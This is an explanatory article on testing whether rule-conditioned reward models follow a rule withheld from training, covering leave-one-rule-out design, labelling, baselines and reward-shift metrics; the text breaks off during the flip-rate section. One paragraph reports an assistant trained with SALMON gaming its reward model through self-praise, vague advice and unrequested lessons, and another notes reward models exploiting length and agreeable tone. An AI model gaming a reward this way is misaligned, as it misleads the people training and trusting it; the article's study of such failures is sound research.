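# Testing whether a reward model follows a rule it was never trained on

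## Reward models that read their rules

A reward model scores an AI system's answers, usually to train the system to give higher-scoring ones. Developers of chat assistants rely on reward models because there is no formula for most of what they want from an answer, such as clarity, tact or the right amount of detail. People, or other AI models, mark the better of two answers, over many pairs. The reward model learns to predict those choices and then scores answers in place of the raters during training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

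An ordinary reward model learns its standard of judgment in training, so a developer who wants a different standard has to gather new comparisons and train again. Some newer reward models instead take written rules as input, such as "answer in under 100 words" or "every figure must have a source", and score answers by them. Changing the rules should then change the scores. One experiment tests whether this holds for an unfamiliar rule by leaving that rule out of the many rule sets used in training, then supplying it and checking whether the rewards change as they should.

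### Learning from pairs of answers

The usual recipe starts from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives the form that reward models use:

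P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

Developers typically build such a model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to a prompt x, where someone chose one answer over the other, to lower the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is large when the model gives the rejected answer a higher reward, and close to zero when it gives the chosen answer a much higher one. The loss depends only on the margin, which is the reward of one answer minus the reward of the other. Adding five points to every reward would leave all the predictions the same,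 so a reward of 7 means nothing without another reward to compare it with.

The loss doesn't include people's reasons for choosing an answer. If they happened to choose longer answers, a reward model can lower the loss about as well by rewarding length as by rewarding substance. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists length and an overly agreeable tone among the cues that reward models overfit. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets and compared its predictions on pairs inside and outside the training subset. In one dataset, where the answers came from 21 different chat models, the identity of the chat model was the strongest predictor of how well the reward model did on a pair. On unseen pairs,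 the reward models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and compliance with the request.

### Putting the rules into the input

Often there is no single right ranking for a reward model to learn. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that human annotators agree on only about 65% of pairwise choices. They disagree partly because context is missing. The best reply to a medical question, for example, depends on whether the person asking is a doctor. The right ranking also depends on the product. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service bot, which should be brief, and a research assistant, which should be thorough, so the same two answers can deserve opposite rankings. Ordinary reward models need a separate dataset and training run for each product.

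Ordinary reward models respond, though weakly, to preferences stated in the user's prompt. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built 1,097 test cases, each with four answers to the same task that differ in style (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure). Each answer is paired with a prompt that makes it the right one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Of the 24 reward models tested, the best ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, and the highest accuracy at picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%. A model that ranked the four answers by general quality, regardless of the prompt, would score 50% and 25%.

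Zhou and Li also reworded every prompt twice. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers the same way across all three wordings in 57.95% of cases. A much larger language model, prompted to write out a full ranking, was nearly as accurate on pairs but kept its ranking in 16.34% of cases. The model that ignores the prompt would score 100% on this measure, so consistency means little without accuracy. These results all concern style preferences in the user's request. They give a baseline for how sensitive reward models are to such requests, but don't show what the models do with a separate list of rules.

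Such a list, with any order of priority among the rules, is a configuration. A configuration-conditioned reward model receives it as a third input, next to the prompt x and the answer y, and its reward becomes r(c, x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula carries over:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ under c) = σ(r(c, x, y₁) − r(c, x, y₂))

The loss stays the same too, except that every training pair now comes with a configuration, and the same pair can appear twice with opposite winners. A rule affects the model's preference only if it changes the margin between the two answers' rewards. If a developer adds a rule and both rewards fall by two points, the margin and the preference stay the same.

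Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, built an early reward model of this kind and called it "instructable". They had a language model compare pairs of answers under one written principle at a time, which gave a preference score for each pair and principle. For each training example, they drew a random handful of principles and turned some into their opposites; the opposite of "concise" was that the answer should avoid addressing the question. The principle with the largest difference in preference score determined which answer counted as better. The reward model learned to output a single number from the prompt, the answer and the principles.

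Sun and colleagues then used this reward model to train an assistant, giving the reward model a list of principles that differed from the one it was trained on. The assistant's answers showed three habits that inflated the reward: vague high-level advice, self-praise, and unrequested lessons added to maths solutions. Sun and colleagues wrote a new principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's input, without collecting any new comparisons, and they report that this was markedly effective. The withheld-rule experiment sets up a similar situation on purpose. Sun and colleagues' result is thin evidence that a reward model can follow a new rule, though, because they judged success mainly by how the assistant behaved and, as Yu and colleagues point out, did not systematically study how the reward model adapts to novel principles.

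SALMON outputs a number directly, while other reward models write a judgment first. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of reward model. Scalar models output only a number, generative models write a critique from which a program extracts the score, and mixed models produce both a critique and a number. The paper also separates pointwise scoring, where every answer gets its own score, from pairwise scoring, where the model only names the best answer. Its own model, DeepSeek-GRM, is generative and pointwise and by default gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10.

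The form of a reward model's output limits what a test can detect. With a scalar model, adding a rule can shift the margin between two responses by a tenth of a point. On a ten-point scale, rounding may hide an effect that small, and a pairwise model shows no effect unless the rule changes which response wins. Sampling several judgments and adding up the scores, as Liu and colleagues do, recovers some of the lost detail.

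The text in the rule slot can change scores. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-27B written principles for a hard set of chat comparisons. Its accuracy rose from 59.1% with no principles to 64.0% with principles it had generated itself, and to 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had filtered. The filter kept only principles that had already led to the right verdict, so the 68.0% partly reflects that selection. GPT-4o improved by less than two percentage points with the filtered principles.

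### Why high scores under familiar rules prove little

A reward model trained on ten rules, with thousands of comparisons for each, could rank 95% of new pairs correctly under those rules without reading its configuration. There are two simpler ways to reach that accuracy.

The model may have memorised what each rule rewards. After enough examples, it can treat the sentence "answer in under 100 words" as a label for short answers. Such a model would do just as well if it were retrained with arbitrary codes like "rule 7" in place of all ten sentences. But it would have no way to apply a developer's new rule that every figure must have a source.

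Or the model may score general quality and ignore the configuration. That works whenever the answer that wins under the rule would have won without it, and benchmarks can be full of such pairs. Pitis and colleagues found this in Preference Bench, a dataset in which every comparison comes with a written criterion. Prometheus-2, a language model whose training data came from the same source, agreed with 95.0% of the labels without the criteria and 95.1% with them, so its high accuracy on this benchmark doesn't show that it follows criteria.

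Pitis and colleagues then built pairs in which each of two criteria favours a different answer, so a model that isn't given the criterion can only guess. Prometheus-2's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 79.9% when it was given the criterion. It therefore did use criteria, which Preference Bench could not show, but it did not use them reliably. The researchers also added an instruction to the Preference Bench pairs to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed this instruction should have disagreed with most of the original labels, but Prometheus-2 still agreed with 71.1% of them and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct with 86.5%, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. These models date from 2024 and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the problem with Preference Bench would be the same for any model.

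Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement from the input of several reward models and found that the scores of the solutions hardly changed. Altering numbers or breaking the chain of reasoning changed the scores greatly. If the scores barely depend on the problem, there is no reason to assume that they depend on one line in a list of rules.

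### Judges and safety classifiers

Much of the evidence on unseen rules comes from two close relatives of reward models, and it transfers only in part.

The first is the language-model judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or grade answers without being trained for the task. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats judges as a separate family from scalar and generative reward models, and places models that score by written rubrics among the generative ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that judges typically work from unwritten criteria. A judge with a rubric in its prompt has the same inputs as a configuration-conditioned reward model and does much the same job, but it has had no reward training from which a rule could be withheld. Its success on a new rule therefore shows what a language model can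 do before reward training, but not whether that training would strengthen or weaken the ability.

The other related models are safety classifiers that read a written policy along with some content or a record of an AI agent's actions, and return a verdict. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on policies of 1 to 100 rules to output a short explanation followed by a list of the violated rules. Small differences in a rule's wording can change the verdict. For example, an agent that tries to send a file and fails has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. Some of their training examples keep the agent's actions fixed and change only the policy, so that the correct verdict changes.

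These classifiers resemble reward models in that a written rule has to change how they assess the same material. Classifiers have also performed differently on familiar and unfamiliar rules. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard reached 89.30% accuracy on the test set that Feng and colleagues built alongside its training data, but 71.82% on DynaBench, an outside benchmark of user-defined policies. DynaGuard, an earlier classifier of the same size, scored 67.30% on the first test set and 74.22% on DynaBench. Unfamiliar policies probably explain some of this pattern, but differences in the material may also contribute, since AdaGuard focuses on agents that use tools and DynaGuard on conversations.

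OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models label content according to whatever policy a developer supplies. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every label right on 46.3% of inputs when applying several policies at once, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than one that reasons from the policy text. A developer who leaves a rule out of a reward model's training should expect a similar loss of accuracy on that rule.

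A verdict is much coarser than a reward, though. A classifier only has to separate answers that break a rule from answers that keep it, and it can treat a new rule as one more item on its list of violations. A reward model has to rank two answers that both keep the rule, or that both break it to different degrees, and it has to weigh the new rule against all the others in the configuration. Good results from classifiers therefore support the claim that a model can apply an unfamiliar rule, but they don't test how much the reward changes. *AdaPRA* (2026) extends the approach with a reward model for data-science agents that receives its rubrics as input and can revise them. If that model's score doesn't change, the model may have missed the rule or rewritten it.

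### Leaving out a rule

Statisticians have long used leave-one-out testing to estimate how well a model will do on new data. They fit the model to all the data points except one, predict the missing point, repeat this for every point, and average the errors. The experiment on reward models leaves out a rule instead, which removes much more than a single data point. When Verhoeven and colleagues hold out preference pairs, the standards behind those pairs still shape the rest of the training data, so their method measures how a reward model handles new answers under old standards. A configuration-conditioned model could pass the same kind of test on the rule "answer in under 100 words" after seeing thousands of other comparisons under that rule. Leaving out the rule removes both its wording and all of those comparisons from training, so at test time the model has to work out from the wording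 alone what the comparisons would otherwise have taught it.

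## The experiment step by step

Imagine a developer who uses one reward model for several products and has written 12 rules for them, in four families of three:

| Family | Rules |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Every figure must have a source. Every quotation must name its speaker. Cite the original document where one exists. |
| Length | Prefer the shorter answer. Use no more than three paragraphs. Leave out background the user didn't ask for. |
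| Tone | Use formal language. Do not praise the user. Do not make jokes. |
| Privacy | Do not name private individuals. Do not repeat the user's contact details. Do not guess at anyone's health. |

Each product has its own configuration, which lists a few of these rules in order of priority. The developer wants to know whether the reward model will follow a thirteenth rule that a customer writes next month. That rule doesn't exist yet, so the experiment treats each of the 12 existing rules in turn as the new one.

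1. List the rules and group those that concern the same thing into families.
2. Build configurations by drawing rules at random, say three at a time, and giving each draw a random order of priority.
3. Collect prompts with at least two answers each and set some prompts aside for testing. For each pair of answers, record which one should win under a given configuration.
4. Choose a rule to withhold and remove every configuration that contains it from the training set.
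5. Train the reward model on what is left.
6. Take a test pair and a configuration that lacks the withheld rule, and note the two rewards. Add the rule, note the rewards again, and compare both verdicts with the labels.
7. Put the rule back, withhold the next one and return to step 4, until every rule has had its turn.

Every fold starts from the same model. Continuing from the previous fold's model would invalidate the test, because that model has already trained on the rule now being tested. The developer also has to choose the training settings and the stopping point using only the familiar rules. To withhold families, the developer runs the same loop over four families instead of 12 rules.

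The loop is a form of leave-one-out testing, for which *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) gives a general formula with N datasets:

average error = (1/N) × Σᵢ (error on dataset i of the model trained without dataset i)

Here each rule counts as a dataset, so N is 12. Researchers have often used this average to pick the best of several training methods. If the developer does the same, the chosen method's average will be too high, because the withheld rules were used to choose it. In that case, the developer should set aside a few extra rules until the end.

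### One fold of the example

Suppose the withheld rule is "every figure must have a source". A user asks how much a new bus lane has cut journey times. Answer A is one sentence that gives a cut of about 12%, from 25 minutes to 22, with no source. Answer B gives the same figures in three sentences and attributes them to the city's traffic survey.

The first test configuration contains only "prefer the shorter answer", so A should win. The second puts the withheld rule above it, so B should win. Say the held-out model gives A 4.0 and B 2.5 under the first configuration. The margin of A over B is 1.5, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into an 82% chance that A is the preferred answer. Under the second configuration the rewards are 3.1 and 3.6. The margin is now −0.5, B is the likely winner at 62%, and the verdict has reversed as it should. (How large the shift of two points ought to have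 been is a separate matter.)

A third configuration has the same two rules in the opposite order, and A should win again. This detects a model that rewards sources whenever the configuration has a rule about them, whatever that rule's rank.

The developer also needs answers that nearly satisfy the rule. *Shieldstral* (2026), a study of a safety classifier, shows how to make them. For each category of harm, a language model wrote one example that belonged to the category and another that belonged only to a neighbouring one. The classifier then got the same question about both, so it could not answer correctly just by detecting that a text was harmful in some way. In the bus lane case, a near miss would be an answer that names the speaker of a quotation but gives figures without sources. If the reward model raises this answer's score as much as B's, it has learned to favour citations in general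 rather than to follow the rule.

### Why conflicting rules need an order

The bus lane example has no correct label without an order of priority, because A keeps one rule and B keeps the other. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a precise test for such cases in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Each criterion gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. A list of criteria supports a winner only if that answer scores highest under every permitted weighting.

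If the sourcing rule has weight w and the length rule has weight 1 − w, A scores 1 − w and B scores w. A's lead is then 1 − 2w, so A wins when w is below one half and B wins when it is above. If the configuration doesn't restrict w, either answer can win. If it ranks the sourcing rule higher, w must be more than one half, so B always wins.

With three rules, a ranking may not determine which answer wins. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 respect the order, yet an answer that follows only the two lower rules beats one that follows only the top rule, by 0.6 to 0.4. The developer therefore has to say whether lower rules can jointly outvote a higher one. The simplest convention is that they can't, and the highest-ranked rule on which the two answers differ determines the winner. Pan and colleagues' weighted sums don't cover this strict priority, so the developer must write it into the labelling procedure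 separately.

Language-model judges can label pairs badly when each answer is better on a different criterion. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight judges, run without step-by-step reasoning, only a list stating which answer did better on each of five criteria. They told the judges not to weight or prioritize criteria or take a majority vote. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. All six judges were right on all 2,855 pairs where one answer won under this rule or the two were equal. But on the 1,345 pairs where each answer was better at something, so neither should have won, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge.

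The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. Across the six judges, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned deciding by majority vote. Where the count was tied, as in the bus lane example, no judge chose the same answer both times, and the judges that named a winner always named the answer labelled A. A preference label from one of these judges for the bus lane pair would therefore reflect the order in which the developer pasted in the answers.

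Reasoning nearly eliminated this fault when the judges saw only the bare lists, leaving 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. It helped less when the instructions were incomplete. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, read the full text of undecided pairs under criteria that didn't state how to trade one off against another. It named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it never stated the assumption it had used to choose. When given an explicit rule to withhold a verdict in such cases, it never named a winner.

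So the developer should leave unordered conflicts out of the accuracy figure or report them separately as "undecided". Otherwise, a reward model that gives the two answers nearly equal rewards, which is the most defensible response, gets marked wrong about half the time. *JudgeProfile* (2026) similarly recommends that people training and evaluating judges state which attributes come first and how to settle trade-offs between them.

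### Where trustworthy labels come from

The most reliable labels come from code. For each answer, the developer records the number of figures, sourced figures, words and paragraphs, and whether the answer names a private individual. One line of code can then check the sourcing rule by testing whether the number of figures equals the number of sourced figures. The 12 rules allow 1,320 ordered configurations of three. If code can check every rule, the facts recorded for a pair of answers are enough to label it under every configuration.

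In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test for image classifiers. Three AI models recorded facts about 8,973 images, such as whether a picture showed a real weapon or a medical setting, but did not judge whether an image broke a policy. A majority vote settled each fact, and all three models agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 entries. Code for each of 28 policies then turned the facts into verdicts. Of the 265 test images, 262 appear under both policies that allow them and policies that block them, so a classifier can't do well by judging the image alone.

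Three models can all agree on a wrong label, so Song and colleagues also had people check the labels. Human judges who saw the image and the policy but not the label agreed with the label 88% of the time on policies used in training and 90% of the time on withheld ones. In a separate audit of data quality, 95% of examples passed. A difference of two or three percentage points between models on such a test could therefore come from doubtful labels.

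Code can't check a rule like "use formal language", so the developer can ask several judges and have people check the result, as Yu and colleagues did for the RewardAnything benchmark. They had ten language models answer each prompt while trying to follow a given principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored every answer from 1 to 5 and ranked the answers. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking in which enough judges, such as three of the four, supported the order of every pair. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

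The two checkers agreed 89% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and has a maximum of 1, was a modest 0.57. Dropping the disputed rankings makes the labels cleaner but also makes the test easier, since the principle is probably hardest to apply in those cases. Yu and colleagues also tested three of the four judges on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 82.5% of pairs correct, though some of its lead may come from having helped make the labels.

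People who apply the same rule can also disagree about the facts. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues took human ratings of how helpful, truthful and harmless two answers were, and applied a fixed decision rule to them. The rule contradicted a rater's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the three other raters. A program applied the same rule without error in both cases, so the whole difference came from whose scores it used. For the tone family, the developer therefore has to decide whose sense of formality the labels represent, and use it throughout.

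### Deleting the affected pairs or relabelling them

After step 4 removes configurations, the experimenter must still decide what to do with the answers labelled under them. Suppose the training set holds a pair of answers, C and D, similar to the bus lane pair. When "every figure must have a source" ranks above "prefer the shorter answer", D wins because it is sourced, even though it is longer.

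The developer can delete this comparison, which is simple but removes a lot of data. When each configuration holds three of the 12 rules, a given rule appears in a quarter of the configurations, and at least one rule from a given family appears in 62%. The held-out model would then do worse partly because it had less training data.

The developer can instead remove the withheld rule from the configuration and work out the winner again. Only "prefer the shorter answer" remains, so C now wins. The training set stays almost the same size, losing only pairs that tie under the remaining rules. Relabeling takes seconds if the labels come from code, but labels from judges require another round of judging. The new label has to replace the old one, because a comparison in which the longer, sourced answer wins under "prefer the shorter answer" is wrong about length and also teaches the model to reward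 sources, even though no remaining rule mentions them.

Relabelling can push the result in the other direction. It leaves many training pairs in which only one answer has sources, and this difference never affects which answer is preferred. A model could learn from these pairs to ignore sources, which would make the withheld rule harder for it to follow than a rule about something absent from its training data. Deletion avoids this problem. I don't expect the two methods to give the same number, and running both on one or two rules would show how much they differ.

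Direct evidence supports keeping test answers out of training. In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) trained an essay scorer that reads a rubric, a written standard for one aspect of an essay, and gives a grade from 0 to 4. They used 500 essays by American school students, each graded by people under six rubrics. They measured success by macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives rare grades as much weight as common ones.

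On rubrics withheld from training, the scorer reached 0.353 when the test essays were also new to it. It reached 0.431 when the researchers added those essays to the training data with their human grades under the other rubrics. Adding the same essays with the scorer's own grades instead gave 0.376, too small a gain over 0.353 to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from the human grades rather than from familiarity with the text.

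One likely reason is that essays with strong evidence also tend to have sound conclusions, so a grade under one rubric partly predicts the grade under another. The roughly 100 essays added to a training set of about 350 may also have helped. Either way, the scorer had an advantage it wouldn't have on a new essay. In the 12-rule experiment, relabelled pairs can stay in training, but the test prompts and their answers should never appear there under any configuration.

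### What to compare the held-out model with

Suppose the held-out model gets 76% of its test verdicts right. To judge that score, we need to compare it with other models' scores on the same test. In the invented results below, every pair appears under two configurations with opposite winners, as A and B do in the bus lane example.

| Model | Training | Correct verdicts (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained reference | All 12 rules | 92% |
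| Random-loss model | All 12 rules, minus a random quarter of the comparisons | 90% |
| Held-out model | 11 rules, with the affected comparisons deleted | 76% |
| Starting model | No reward training | 68% |
| Rule-blind model | The held-out model's comparisons, without the configurations | 50% |

The fully trained reference shows how well the model applies this rule after training on examples of it. The gap between the reference's score and the 76% scored without those examples is 16 points. If the reference had also scored 76%, withholding the rule would not have lowered the score, and the remaining errors would come from a hard rule or bad labels.

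*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such a reference to test a safety classifier on policies it hadn't trained on. Given the policies but no labelled examples, the classifier reached 92% of the reference's performance at telling safe from unsafe responses. It was much worse at identifying which policy a response broke, scoring 0.271 out of a maximum of 1. It needed 50 labelled examples per policy to reach 93% of the reference's performance on that task. The first result alone would have suggested that the classifier had learned the new policies almost as well as the old ones.

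The random-loss model is used to distinguish the effect of the missing rule from the effect of having less training data. The developer removes as many comparisons from its training set as from the held-out model's, but picks them at random, so plenty of examples of the rule remain. It scores 90% in the table, so two of the 16 points are due to the smaller training set and 14 to the absence of the rule. If the developer relabels comparisons instead of deleting them, the training set barely shrinks and this model is hardly needed.

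Testing the starting model as well shows whether training on the other 11 rules helped. On their 50 unfamiliar principles, Yu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model got 81.9% of pairs right, compared with 71.3% for the model they had started from. An improvement like that isn't guaranteed. *LPG* (2026) took responses that broke a policy and deleted only the violated rule from the policy, so the correct verdict changed to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to follow written policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The two models differ in more than their training, so this doesn't prove that policy training caused the worse result, but it is a good reason to test the starting model every time.

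In a scalar reward model, the layer that produces the reward doesn't exist before training, so the developer has to prompt the starting model to compare the answers in words. Part of the difference between the two models may then come from the change in output format. Reward models that write out a judgment avoid this problem, because the starting model can do the same task in the same format.

The rule-blind model shows how many verdicts a model can get right without reading the rules. Yu and colleagues trained and tested a version of their model with the principles removed, and it still got 67.4% of pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. That 17.4-point advantage over guessing was more than half of the full model's. The way they collected answers may explain this, since all ten language models were trying to follow the principle, and the stronger ones probably succeeded more often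 whatever the principle was.

Bei and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained five more classifiers, each without one of five sets of safety policies. They tested each classifier on responses from the set left out of its training, without supplying that set's policies. Given one unsafe and one safe response, the classifiers ranked the unsafe one as more suspicious 93.0% of the time on average, compared with 95.8% when the policies had been part of training. Much of what one policy forbids also looks bad under the others, so a high score on an unfamiliar safety policy is poor evidence that a classifier has used it.

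When each pair appears under two configurations with opposite winners, as in the pairs that Pitis and colleagues built, a rule-blind model scores exactly 50%, so the developer doesn't need to train one. Training one is still essential for benchmarks where each pair appears under only one configuration.

### What the experiment costs

Training twice on the same data gives slightly different models, because the new layer's initial values and the order of the examples are random. The developer therefore repeats each training run with different random seeds, commonly at least three. Withholding one rule at a time requires 13 models (12 held-out models and one fully trained reference), or 39 training runs with three seeds. Withholding one family at a time requires five models (four held-out models and the reference), or 15 runs.

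The starting model needs no training. A random-loss model adds three training runs in either design, because the share of data removed is the same for every rule in the example, and the same for every family. If the test set requires rule-blind models, each fold needs its own, which adds 36 training runs if the folds are split by rule, or 12 if they are split by family.

This is practical for a small model. Ashok Kumar and colleagues report that training and testing their 8-billion-parameter scorer took six to eight hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 39 trainings would take 10 to 13 days on one processor, and 15 would take four or five. Their training set was small, though, and a developer with a much larger model and hundreds of thousands of comparisons might only have enough computing power for the families.

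### Whether anyone has run it

Searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no paper that retrains a reward model once for each withheld rule, though companies may have done this privately. The published tests of reward models on new rules use one fixed split. Yu and colleagues, for example, train on 150 principles and test on 50 others. Liu and colleagues did retrain DeepSeek-GRM, but only once, and they left out a mathematics dataset rather than a rule.

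The basic idea is older than these models. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022) tested an automatic evaluator of dialogue on understandability, a quality it had never been trained on. Its ranking correlated with human judgments at 0.468, compared with 0.327 for the best version of a rival metric. The test withheld only one quality, so it is unclear whether understandability was an easy case.

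Fixed splits are also the norm for safety classifiers. Song and colleagues trained on one group of policies and tested on 16 familiar and 12 withheld ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains on one of five policies and tests on others. With a fixed split, a lower score on the withheld policies may not be due to unfamiliarity alone, because the two groups can differ in other ways. The F1 score of Song and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter classifier fell from 86.8% on familiar policies to 67.0% on withheld ones. But the model they started from, which had trained on neither group, also fell, from 29.0% to 12.1%. Gemini 3 Flash, which hadn't had their training either, rose from 67.0% to 74.2%.

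The two groups of policies evidently differ in difficulty, and the difference depends on the model. With only one split, the developer can't separate this difference from the effect of withholding rules from training. With rotation, the reference model trains on every rule, and each rule is withheld from one other model. The developer then compares those two models on the same pairs for that rule.

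Researchers in neighbouring fields do retrain with a different task or set of policies held out each time. *MindTopo* (2026) trained five models, each on four of five spatial reasoning tasks, and tested each on the task left out. *LatentGym* (2026) did the same with four game-like environments and compared every model with the one it started from. Bei and colleagues rotated through five sets of safety policies, but they didn't give the classifier the held-out policies in that test, so the test couldn't show whether the classifier would follow them.

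Ashok Kumar and colleagues' essay scorer comes closest to the full design. It uses six rubrics, two for each of three skills. They trained three scorers, each without the rubrics for one skill, and gave each one the text of its two missing rubrics at test time. On essays that were also absent from training, macro F1 was 0.353, up from 0.222 for the starting model. GPT-5 reached 0.450 without training on the task.

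The improvement over the starting model is less impressive than it looks. The share of exactly correct grades rose only from 37.2% to 39.9%. Ashok Kumar and colleagues explain that the starting model gave most essays one of a few common grades, and that training taught it to use the whole scale. Any rubric could have taught this useful skill, so it is little evidence that the model understands the new ones. The main results also don't include a scorer trained on all six rubrics, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from withholding rubrics and how much from the difficulty of grading essays. And because the scorer applies one rubric at a time, the three folds couldn't test whether a new rule overrides a familiar one.

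## What counts as a correct change in reward

In the bus lane example, the unsourced answer A led the sourced answer B by 1.5 points until the developer added the rule "every figure must have a source". B then led by 0.5. To measure such a change, write the margin of B over A under a configuration c as

m(c) = r(c, x, B) − r(c, x, A)

The reward shift is the margin with the rule minus the margin without it:

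reward shift = m(c + rule) − m(c)

In the example it is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0. A positive shift favours B and a negative one favours A.

### Why the shift uses margins

The reward for A went from 4.0 to 3.1, and the reward for B went from 2.5 to 3.6. These changes don't measure the rule's effect on each answer, because the loss fixes rewards only up to a constant. That constant can differ from one configuration to the next, so neither reward can be compared with its earlier value. Pitis and colleagues compare differences in reward between answers for the same reason when they analyse a reward model's errors.

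Margins also cancel any effect that a rule's text has on all answers alike. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict, from the criterion alone, whether a language-model judge would find that an answer met it. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. This is probably partly because some criteria are harder to meet. But the judge also failed answers more often under criteria containing words like "fail" and "not", so strict phrasing may lower verdicts for all answers. If a strict-sounding rule lowers the rewards for A and B by one point each, the reward shift is correctly zero.

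In the Bradley–Terry model, the margin is the logarithm of the odds that B is the preferred answer. A shift of 2.0 multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, so B's chance rises from 18% to 62%. Developers can also measure the shift in reward models that output the label of the better answer instead of scores, if they can read the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B". The logarithm of B's probability divided by A's then serves as the margin.

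The size of a shift is harder to compare between models. Doubling every reward doubles every shift without changing any verdict, and longer training can widen the margins in this way. Before comparing a held-out model with the fully trained reference, the developer should check their shifts on rules that both models trained on. If the held-out model's shifts are half as large on those rules too, a half-sized shift on the withheld rule is not evidence that the model follows that rule poorly.

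### Four requirements

A correct change in reward meets four requirements:

1. The margin moves in the right direction, towards the answer that follows the rule better.
2. The shift is large enough to reverse the preference wherever the configuration calls for a reversal.
3. The margin stays where it was on pairs that the rule does not touch, such as two answers without any figures.
4. The result is the same when the developer rewords the rule without changing its meaning, or lists the rules in another order without changing their priority.

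The direction of the change is the easiest measure to check and the most sensitive. A shift of 0.1 towards B on every pair may not reverse any verdicts, but it would be good evidence that the model has picked up something from the rule. A model that shifts at random gets the direction right half the time, so the developer should report the share of pairs that shift in the right direction and compare it with 50%.

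The labels record which answer wins but not by how much, so they set a limit on the size of the shift rather than a single correct value. That limit depends on the rule's rank. In the bus lane example, the length rule gives A a lead of 1.5. The shift has to exceed 1.5 if the sourcing rule ranks above the length rule, but stay under 1.5 if it ranks below, because A should then still win. The shift in the fully trained reference gives the developer a fuller idea of the right size.

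On untouched pairs, the developer should average the absolute shifts. If one margin moves a point towards A and another moves a point towards B, the signed average is zero, although the model was wrong both times. Any extra text in the input will move the margins a little, and a reasonable allowance for this is the amount they move when the developer rewords a familiar rule. The developer also has to decide in advance which pairs count as untouched. For example, if one answer has one unsourced figure and another has five, both break the rule as written. The developer should expect no shift if the rule is meant to be all-or-nothing, but a shift towards the first answer if the number of missing sources matters.

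Rewording needs a similar check, because a small change in wording can change the rule. An answer with two sourced figures and one unsourced figure breaks the rule "every figure must have a source" but arguably satisfies "give sources for figures". Someone has to confirm that the same answer should win under each paraphrase before the developer counts a different result as a mistake. These paraphrases appear only at test time; paraphrases in the training data would be a form of leakage.

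In the 12-rule example, a rule's position in the list is its priority, so shuffling the list changes which answer should get the higher reward. To test whether position alone affects the reward, the developer can write the rank into each line, as in "Priority 1: every figure must have a source", and then shuffle the lines.

### How competing rules affect the flip rate

The simplest summary of a test is the flip rate. This is the share of pairs whose verdict reverses in the right direction, out of all the pairs whose verdict should reverse when the developer adds the rule. The flip rate is easy to understand, but it depends on the other rules in the configuration as well as on the reward shift.

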